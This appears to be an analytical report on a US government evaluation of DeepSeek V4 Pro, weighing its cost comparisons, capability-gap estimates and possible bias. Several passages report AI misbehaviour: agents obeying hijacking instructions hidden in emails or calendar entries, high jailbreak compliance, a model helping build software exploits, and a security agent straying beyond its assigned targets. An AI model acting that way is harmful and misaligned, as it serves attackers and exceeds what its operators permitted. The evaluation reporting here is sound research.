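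Both exclusions had plausible technical reasons, but CAISI could have avoided them. It could have repeated the failed GPT-5.4 mini run on ARC-AGI-2. On PortBench, it could have counted only programs that passed, say, 90% of the hidden tests, or reported the average cost of an attempt beside the average score. The models' scores of 44% and 41% were close enough that even a simple comparison of total spending would have been fair. It isn't clear which model would have benefited from including PortBench. Porting a program involves rereading the same code many times, which favours V4 Pro because its price for cached input is low, but each new file counts as uncached input.

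CAISI also measured cost only at the highest reasoning settings, which are rarely the cheapest way to use a model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, reducing V4 Pro's reasoning from "max" to "high" lowers its score from 80.6% to 79.4% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 90.1% to 89.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Many customers would accept losing a point to save tokens. OpenAI's model has lower settings too, and either model might have been cheaper if CAISI had compared them at the cheapest setting that reached a given score.

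### Whom did the filter favour?

The filter made it harder for DeepSeek to look cheap, because a comparison with one of the leading American models would have shown a far larger saving. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million uncached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, or 2.9 and 8.6 times as much as V4 Pro. Willison's March 2026 post on GPT-5.4 mini lists Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, which is 2.9 and 7.2 times as much as V4 Pro.

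If cached input costs a tenth of the uncached price, as it does for GPT-5.4, the bug-fixing example would cost about $1.10 with GPT-5.5 and about $1.00 with Opus 4.6. It would cost 16 cents with V4 Pro. The more expensive models might need fewer tokens, but on a short question with a long answer, GPT-5.5 would have to generate less than an eighth as many tokens as V4 Pro to cost the same.

A good reply to this criticism is that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are better models. A customer who pays more for GPT-5.5 gets solutions to tasks that V4 Pro would fail. CAISI wanted to know whether V4 Pro was good value for its level of ability. An evaluator who wanted to make DeepSeek look good could have compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 and reported a saving of more than 80%.

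But the reply is weaker for CAISI's measure, because CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. GPT-5.5's greater ability didn't benefit the customer on those tasks. A company might reasonably want to know how much it would save by sending its easier work to V4 Pro and keeping GPT-5.5 for the rest. CAISI could have calculated this from runs it had already done.

Filtering by price per token created another problem, because a model with expensive tokens can still be fairly cheap per task. In 2025, xAI published a comparison on FRAMES, a test that requires a model to search for facts and combine them. Grok 4.1 Fast cost an average of 4.8 cents per task, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost 7.8 cents. Anthropic charged about 30 times as much for output tokens, but its model cost only about 1.6 times as much to use. Search-tool fees and differences in how much text the models used probably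 explain most of the discrepancy. xAI ran the comparison to promote its own product, but the difference in cost was still small. CAISI may have excluded similar American models before measuring their cost per task.

Gemini 3 Flash would have been harder to beat on cost than GPT-5.4 mini. If it had used the same number of tokens as GPT-5.4 mini, its tasks would have cost a third less, and V4 Pro would have ranged from about 30% cheaper than Gemini 3 Flash to more than twice as expensive. V4 Pro would have been cheaper only on benchmarks where it cost at least a third less than GPT-5.4 mini. Omitting Gemini 3 Flash therefore probably helped DeepSeek, although the rule itself worked against the company.

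DeepSeek also had a cheaper model, V4 Flash, which cost $0.14 for uncached input and $0.28 for output. On public tests, V4 Flash is a closer match for GPT-5.4 mini than V4 Pro is. According to the developers' figures, V4 Flash is level with GPT-5.4 mini on GPQA-Diamond and leads by about seven points on Humanity's Last Exam and five on Toolathlon. GPT-5.4 mini leads by two points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and by three on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal.

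OpenAI charged 16 times as much for GPT-5.4 mini's output as DeepSeek did for V4 Flash's. CAISI was evaluating V4 Pro and did not have to include V4 Flash. But a customer choosing between American and Chinese models at GPT-5.4 mini's level could have chosen a much cheaper Chinese model than the one CAISI tested.

### DeepSeek's discount

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April, cached input cost $0.145 per million tokens, according to the technology news site Parameter (2026). Two days later, DeepSeek cut that price by 90%. In the announcement, which TechNews (2026) reproduced, DeepSeek also reminded developers that a 75% discount on V4 Pro was "still active".

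The discount was due to end on 5 May, but DeepSeek extended it to 31 May. On 22 May, it said it would keep the lower price permanently. A notice on its price page, quoted in Hacker News' *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent* (2026), set the new standard price at a quarter of the original. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* then listed $0.003625 for cached input, $0.435 for uncached input and $0.87 for output.

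The last column below gives the cost of the bug-fixing example at each price.

| V4 Pro price | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price at launch, 24 April | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $0.229 |
| List price from 26 April (used by CAISI) | $0.0145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $0.164 |
| Discounted price, permanent after 31 May | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.041 |

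CAISI tested V4 Pro in the last week of April and published on 1 May, so the discount was in force for most or all of that time. The cached price in its table is the one DeepSeek introduced on 26 April, so CAISI took its prices on or after that date. It probably knew about the discount, since DeepSeek mentioned it in the same post as the new cached price.

CAISI's cost comparison left out DeepSeek's discount and did not mention it. There was a case for leaving it out, because the discount was due to end four days after CAISI published and a comparison based on it could soon have been out of date. But DeepSeek made the discount permanent three weeks later, and CAISI has not changed the comparison on its page, which it last updated on 2 May.

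The discount cut all three prices by the same proportion, so we can correct CAISI's results without running any tests. V4 Pro's cost on every benchmark falls to a quarter of what CAISI reported. Where it was 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, it becomes 88% cheaper, and where it was 41% more expensive, it becomes 65% cheaper. V4 Pro would therefore be cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks instead of five. Anyone who bought access from DeepSeek on the day of the report would already have paid these lower prices.

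At the discounted price, the filter would also have given a different answer. GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.7 times as much as V4 Pro for uncached input, 5.2 times as much for output and about 21 times as much for cached input, which is almost certainly "significantly more per token". Gemini 3 Flash would also have failed, since its output cost 3.4 times as much. Grok 4.1 Fast was still cheaper than V4 Pro for uncached input and output, but it was too weak. Probably none of the American models in the table would have passed, and CAISI would have had nothing to compare V4 Pro with. The filter leaves no models to compare when one is much cheaper than every rival of similar ability, which is when a cost comparison would favour it most.

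Some press accounts got the prices wrong. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026) gave the full input price as $0.145, but that was the launch price for cached input. Uncached input cost 12 times as much. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) correctly compared V4 Pro's new uncached price of 3 yuan, about 44 cents, with the $5 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 cost about 11 times as much as V4 Pro for uncached input and 34 times as much for output.

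The lower price also changed when DeepSeek replaced the preview with a finished version of V4 Pro in August. DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak rates from 16 August, and DeepSeek (2026) said the off-peak rates would be half the peak ones. The corrected results above therefore apply to the preview model at the prices DeepSeek charged from late April until mid-August.

### Plotting cost against capability

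CAISI could have avoided the filter by plotting cost against capability for every model it tested. A model is good value if no other model is both cheaper and more capable. Economists call the line through these models the Pareto frontier. Google used such a chart to advertise Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek published one for its own models at different reasoning settings.

Published prices and scores give a rough idea of what a cost-performance frontier would have shown. At April list prices for output tokens, Gemini 3 Flash narrowly beats V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, scoring 90.4% at $3.00 against 90.1% at $3.48. On Humanity's Last Exam, V4 Pro scores higher, which justifies its higher price. GPT-5.4 mini is off the frontier on both tests, because Gemini 3 Flash scores higher and costs less. CAISI's key findings called GPT-5.4 mini the "most cost-competitive" American model, which is a strange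 choice unless it used far fewer tokens.

A proper chart would use the total cost of running each model on the whole set of tasks, including failures. It would need no threshold for "significantly" and no single reference model. Readers could see both how much more GPT-5.5 costs and how much more it can do, though they would still have to decide how much the additional ability is worth to them. CAISI had already run GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on all nine benchmarks and had capability scores for both, so the extra work would have been small. When DeepSeek cut its price, CAISI would have had to move only one point on the chart, whereas the filter would have required it to find a new American model.

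## Do other measurements of the gap agree with CAISI's?

Other measurements mostly agree with CAISI's when they measure the same thing. Most comparisons of Chinese with American models, and of open with closed models on private tests, find a lag of roughly six to ten months, close to CAISI's eight. The shorter figures mostly come from comparing open-weight with closed models, or from tests that developers can practise for. It is much less clear whether the gap is widening, because the answer depends on the starting date and the choice of tests.

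### V4 Pro on two other indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each combine many benchmarks into one number. For the ECI, Epoch AI estimates models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty together, much as CAISI does, but from scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Those scores come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and some of the benchmarks are private. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests, using weights it chooses.

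Epoch AI, which scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks, listed V4 Pro without a score in the data for its May 2026 analysis of the gap. Artificial Analysis tested V4 Pro on the day it came out. Its *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives V4 Pro a score of 52, ten points above DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 and two below Kimi K2.6.

K2.6 gives a rough idea of where V4 Pro would have landed on Epoch's scale. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Opus 4.6 at 155.3, while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the two indexes are highly correlated, so V4 Pro would probably have scored close to GPT-5. CAISI also placed V4 Pro close to GPT-5, a match that GPT-5's published benchmark results had left in doubt. Epoch's results give that match some support,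 but it is limited because the margins of error for K2.6 and GPT-5 each span about 11 points.

These scores also suggest that leaving out K2.6 made little difference to CAISI's evaluation. K2.6 was two points ahead of V4 Pro on the overall index, but V4 Pro led 1,554 to 1,484 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of agents doing real-world work.

### Turning a score into months

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the leading model as significantly better unless the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

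This rule is generous, because a model can be behind in 90% of the recalculations and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average gap rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The same data can therefore give a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

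CAISI counted from GPT-5's release, which gives a longer lag than Epoch's day-by-day method would. On Epoch's scores, no model clearly beat GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. If V4 Pro is exactly as good as GPT-5, the frontier was still at V4 Pro's level in mid-November. Even if Epoch and CAISI agreed on how good V4 Pro is, Epoch's method would then give a lag of about five months instead of eight and a half.

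CAISI's trend lines avoid this problem because they keep rising between releases. CAISI used them to estimate a lead of roughly eight months, so the counting rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Chinese models, open models and private tests

CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch's four-month gap is between open-weight and closed models. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But they can differ when a leading Chinese model is closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview as the top Chinese model on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026, ten points ahead of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.

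Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. By mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag had reached eight months. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, scaling01 fitted trend lines to newer ECI scores and estimated a lag of about six months.

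CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the low end of the range that *How far behind are open models* found on private benchmarks. The paper set a series of score thresholds on 17 benchmarks and measured how long after the first closed model the first open one reached each threshold. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference after mid-2024.

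The private figure could be too high because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation there can lower the scores. This worry applies less to CAISI, which ran V4 Pro itself.

A commenter on the post asked how including V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 would change the results. V4 Pro would be about five months behind Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at the higher thresholds, and eight to nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro at the lower ones. One of the researchers agreed with this reading but did not want to mix in CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models under different settings.

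### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's figure of three to six months is an informal estimate. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company inferred the lag from V4 Pro falling "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but showed no calculation. Those two models were about two months old, so DeepSeek stated a longer lag than its comparison required. DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 came out a day before V4 Pro, too late to include.

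In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. Seven months is slightly above DeepSeek's range, but the top of that range is only two months below CAISI's figure.

### The 2.7% gap on Arena

Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", citing the best American model's lead of only 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The 2.7% is the 39-point difference between Opus 4.6, at 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464.

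The percentage means very little, because these ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. Expressed as a percentage, CAISI's 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro would be 58%. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time.

The top American score on Arena rose from 1,405 points in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap is roughly five months. The gap that Stanford HAI called closed is therefore within the range that DeepSeek gave for its own lag.

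The 2.7% figure predates V4 Pro's release, so it isn't that model's score. Arena votes also show which answers people like, not whether a program works or a hacking attempt succeeds. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

| Source | What it compares | When | Tests | Private tests? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro and the US frontier | April 2026 | 9 benchmarks | Two | About 8 months |
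| Epoch AI | China and US | 2023 to late 2025 | ECI | Some | 7 months on average |
| scaling01 | China and US | July 2026 | ECI | Some | 6.1 months |
| scaling01 | China and US | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Partly | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed | January to May 2026 | ECI | Some | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed | 2026 | 9 benchmarks | No | 4–6 months |
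| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed | 2026 | 8 benchmarks | Yes, though some only partly | 8–10 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | DeepSeek's selection | Mostly public | 3–6 months |
| Stanford HAI | China and US | March 2026 | Votes on Arena | No fixed tests | 39 points (2.7%) |

### Is the gap widening?

People who agree on the size of the gap in May 2026 can still disagree about how it is changing. The Decoder contrasted CAISI's chart, where the US and Chinese lines move apart, with one from Artificial Analysis, where the distance stays roughly constant. CAISI never wrote that the gap was widening.

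The American and Chinese lines in CAISI's chart may diverge only slightly. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 read approximate values off the chart and concluded that the slopes were similar. On those readings, the Chinese line rises from about 150 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to 800 for V4 Pro, or 43 points a month. The American line rises from about 100 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 1,260 for GPT-5.5, or 50 points a month. R1 would then have been about seven months behind the American line and V4 Pro about nine.

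A widening of two months in 15 is no larger than the error in the readings. tomwong001 put Opus 4.6 at about 1,100. That is 100 points above CAISI's published score, a difference equivalent to two months.

The trend also depends on where the chart starts. R1 was an unusually strong release, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around then and has grown since. On Arena, R1 was only five points behind the best American model in February 2025. If CAISI's Chinese line starts with R1, as tomwong001's notes indicate, it starts when the gap was near its narrowest. A chart that started in May 2024, when Epoch measured a gap of 14 months, would show China catching up.

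The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 lagged by 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months on Epoch's. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027 but never catch up on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and scaling01 suspected that Chinese developers were training for such tasks because they are easy to see and practise.

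Artificial Analysis also revises its tests, which makes it harder to track a model over time. V4 Flash scored 1,388 on GDPval-AA in April, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 1,189 on the test's second version in July. The country chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses Item Response Theory, as CAISI does, so it differs from the chart The Decoder saw.

Other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models are catching up faster. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On newer tests of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2.

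But Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to reach a fixed target. Closed models kept improving in the meantime, so open developers could catch up with old models faster without getting closer to the newest ones. Together, the measurements fit a gap that has widened and narrowed at different times since early 2025 better than one that is steadily growing or shrinking.

### Would better agent harnesses change the result?

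In Brand and Lambert's round-up, Florian Brand argued that CAISI's and Epoch's set-ups are too simple to show what models can do. On coding tasks, the model gets a command line, a loop and a fixed number of tokens. Programmers use fuller harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and AI developers train their models in them. The criticism fits CAISI better than Epoch, because Epoch's index also includes scores that developers reported from their own set-ups.

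CAISI used the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect. In ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model thinks about the task, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result and repeats. On PortBench, each model could continue until it had used one million weighted tokens. CAISI used the same agent and token limits for every model so that the results would be comparable. If Opus 4.6 had run in Claude Code and V4 Pro in a basic loop, nobody could have told how much of the difference came from the software.

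Giving each model its own best set-up, as Brand proposed, better shows what it can do, but requires the evaluator to put equal effort into every model. Brand's main example is also a poor fit for PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78% with CAISI's simple agent. Brand wrote that some benchmarks imply that models can't port applications to another programming language, even though Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had moved from Zig to Rust with a million changed lines.

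The fixed token limit could have lowered V4 Pro's scores more than its rivals'. Artificial Analysis found that V4 Pro used 190 million output tokens on its full index, among the most of any model it had tested. A model that writes more at each step reaches the limit after fewer steps. CAISI has not said how often V4 Pro ran out of tokens on PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond. If that happened often, a higher limit would probably narrow the gap.

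Better harnesses could also widen the gap. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it. American companies that develop a model and a harness together might gain more from Brand's proposal than DeepSeek would.

Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does, and expects open models to struggle as the frontier moves into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where good training data is harder to get and there are few reliable tests. CAISI could measure the harness's effect by running V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks twice, once with the ReAct agent and once with each developer's recommended harness.

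### Later tests on new tasks

In November 2026, the Israeli firm A Security tested seven models on web applications with planted security flaws. It had created the applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. All the models worked inside the same four-agent system. Infosecurity Magazine reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, finding 93% of the flaws in each of three runs. GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run.

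The gap between 93% and 86% is only one flaw, since each application had 14 and the scores correspond to 13 and 12. The models were also following up a shared list of 100 leads, which is easier than searching from scratch. The American models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already four months old.

DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, but these figures leave out several parts of a full scan. DeepSeek's model also strayed from its assigned lead more often, on at least 4.5% of leads compared with under 2.5% for the others. That is a drawback for a company testing its own systems, because the agent could touch systems it had no permission to test.

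CAISI found V4 Pro furthest behind GPT-5.5 in hacking. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat several American models on hacking tasks that were new to all of them. This is good evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on tests their developers have seen. It doesn't show that CAISI's hacking score for V4 Pro was wrong, because V4.1 Flash is a different model.

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, also reported that DeepSeek had closed much of the gap since the V4 previews. On its test of complicated professional instructions, a later version of V4 Pro reached 83% of the top score for less than a tenth of the cost. Surge designed and ran the test itself. A share of the top score is also no easier to convert into a gap in months than Arena's percentage.

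## Is there evidence that CAISI tilted the test?

There is good evidence that CAISI's superiors wanted American models to come out ahead, but little that CAISI rigged its tests. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, and its secretary has used CAISI's findings to do so. But CAISI published findings that a biased evaluator would have avoided, including its verdict on V4 Pro's cost. The remaining grounds for suspicion are mostly choices that CAISI did not explain, and these choices make an accidental tilt hard to rule out.

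### CAISI's place in the government

CAISI works with American AI companies and also judges their Chinese competitors. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government and a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI also takes instructions from the secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick. When it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the terms of earlier partnerships had changed to reflect his directives.

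The centre is small and easy to overrule. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million and notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its findings. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration disliked his former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July. Burns's removal shows that the White House was willing to interfere with CAISI, but the quarrel behind it was with an American company. There is no public evidence that anyone outside CAISI influenced V4 Pro's scores.

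Officials have more obvious control over what CAISI publishes. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a first-hand account of CAISI testing DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

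Despite the pause, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint assessment with the UK of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 six days later. Both models are Chinese. If officials allow reports on Chinese models and hold back those on American ones, the public will get a one-sided picture even if every test is fair.

### What officials wanted from the results

In NIST's announcement of CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation did report security problems, but low benchmark scores don't make a model dangerous to use.

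Lutnick did something similar with Kimi K3 in July 2026. He posted that CAISI's report showed the model was still behind America's leading models and that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI. The report was a preliminary assessment of hacking ability, so it could not support a claim about AI in general.

The Decoder remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but its only evidence was the contrast between CAISI's chart and Artificial Analysis's. Lutnick's statements make the suspicion reasonable, but they are weaker evidence about the V4 Pro evaluation itself, which CAISI published without a quote from him or any other politician.

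American politicians also don't all benefit from a wide gap. A House committee concluded in 2025 that the US lead was probably closer to three months than the often-quoted 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The same committee accused DeepSeek of evading export controls, and a narrow lead made its warnings more urgent. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that in July 2026 David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, used Kimi K3's success to argue for light regulation. Unlike Lutnick, who wanted to show that America was winning, Sacks wanted to show that it might lose. We therefore can't tell from the political pressure on CAISI which way its results would have leaned.

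### The September 2025 evaluation

Critics had already accused CAISI's 2025 evaluation of bias, which makes it a useful comparison. NIST reported that CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark.

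The harshest findings were about security. An agent based on DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted it from its task. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 Pro |
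| American models | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| Benchmarks | 19, including security and censorship | 9, all for capability |
| Model used for cost | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Cost result | American model 35% cheaper on average over 13 benchmarks | V4 Pro cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Politician quoted in the announcement | Lutnick | None |

The report was immediately useful to people who wanted restrictions. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would build support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

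Besides criticizing the private tests and missing competitors, Hartford objected that NIST had given no method for its claim about cost. This seems unfair. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the full report explained why CAISI had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the comparison's limits. Hartford also described the finding as a higher cost per token, but CAISI had measured the cost of completing tasks.

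The 2026 evaluation repeated several features that critics had disliked. CAISI used private tests, drew its American models only from OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared DeepSeek's cost with that of one small OpenAI model. But this time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. If CAISI had chosen this kind of comparison to make Chinese models look expensive, it had a good reason to drop it in 2026, but it kept the comparison and published the result. It did leave out DeepSeek's temporary discount, which made V4 Pro's advantage look smaller than it was.

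CAISI also dropped the subjects on which DeepSeek had done worst. The V4 Pro evaluation has no results on censorship, jailbreaks or hijacking. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI still tested for censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda, and asked whether it would test for them in future. CAISI's reasons are unknown, but an evaluator determined to discredit DeepSeek would hardly have left out the tests most likely to embarrass it.

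### How CAISI treated Chinese models

CAISI's description of V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated is only weak evidence of fairness, because even an evaluator biased toward American models could say this about a model that still trails them. CAISI said much the same about Kimi K2 Thinking in December, and in July it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

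The cost verdict is better evidence that CAISI did not tilt the test, because it gave customers a reason to choose DeepSeek. CAISI also checked for a faulty installation by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. Although this check left out the agent harness, it counts in CAISI's favour, because an evaluator who wanted V4 Pro to fail would have had no reason to run it.

The most surprising result came in July, when CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on GLM-5.2 and none of them hijacked it. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, to make the agent work for the attacker. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

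CAISI built this hijacking test itself and kept it private, as it did with PortBench. The test still produced a result favorable to a Chinese model, and CAISI put that result in its executive summary. Other findings were less favorable to GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that the model never refused to help develop working attacks on software and answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

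CAISI also tried to run GLM-5.2 as its developer intended. It used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt and chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to offer customers the same one. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that compression had not made the model much worse. These are signs of good practice, but they don't show that CAISI took equal care with V4 Pro two months earlier.

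### Where an unintended tilt could remain

CAISI did not define the thresholds in its cost filter, did not publish PortBench, which it built itself, and left some of V4 Pro's Chinese rivals out of the results. None of these choices proves bias, but even an honest evaluator can make choices that favour one side. Readers have to trust CAISI about things it could have explained.

PortBench matters most here because CAISI uses it to dispute Chinese developers' claims about their models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test of its own. The gap was about 18 points on PortBench, compared with about four on the public SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI may well be right, but Z.ai can't examine the main evidence against its claim.

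According to the July report, CAISI also ran the capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models without the system-level safeguards that make the public versions refuse some requests. GPT-5.5's July scores match its May scores after rounding, so CAISI probably used the same runs in the May evaluation of V4 Pro, which doesn't mention safeguards. The public GPT-5.5 might therefore refuse more hacking tasks than its 71% score on CTF-Archive-Diamond suggests.

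This was a reasonable way to measure ability, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. It probably didn't put V4 Pro at a disadvantage. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, without any system-level safeguards, and left every model's refusal training intact. But CAISI should have said in May what it had done, since V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by the most in hacking.

The special versions also suggest that CAISI had help from American developers, while its V4 Pro report mentions no contact with DeepSeek. On Hacker News, ollin worried about this sort of imbalance. There is no sign that a fault lowered V4 Pro's scores, but DeepSeek may have had less chance than the American developers to notice one. CAISI could reduce this risk by sending each developer the transcripts of its model's failures on public tasks before publishing.

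### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 and published their assessment a week after Moonshot AI released the model. They found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the strongest American models.

ExploitBench, which CAISI had also given to GLM-5.2, tests how well models can attack Chrome. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test simulates a company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two institutes reported this even though it weakened any claim of a simple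 American victory.

A partner can catch faulty installations, question how the other team interprets the results and refuse to sign a conclusion it considers unsupported. AISI was well placed to do this. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities that AISI found in their models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes AISI's technical credibility as world-leading, though Chatham House is also British. AISI had also spent years publishing tests of American models, so it is harder to accuse it of looking for faults only in Chinese ones.

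But the institutes published a single, joint set of results and did not say who had run each test. The charts credit only CAISI and NIST, and the overall hacking score uses CAISI's statistical method. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was 24% in the joint report, but 21.4% in CAISI's own report earlier that month. The difference is small but about three times the standard error CAISI gave, and neither institute explained it. If each had tested K3 separately and published its own figures, readers could have seen how much the results depended on who ran the test.

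The British institute's participation in the K3 assessment also doesn't show that the V4 Pro evaluation was reliable. The K3 assessment covered only hacking, so AISI did not check PortBench, the eight-month estimate or the cost comparison. ExploitBench is public, and anyone with the right equipment can rerun it, which may be a better safeguard than a second government's involvement.

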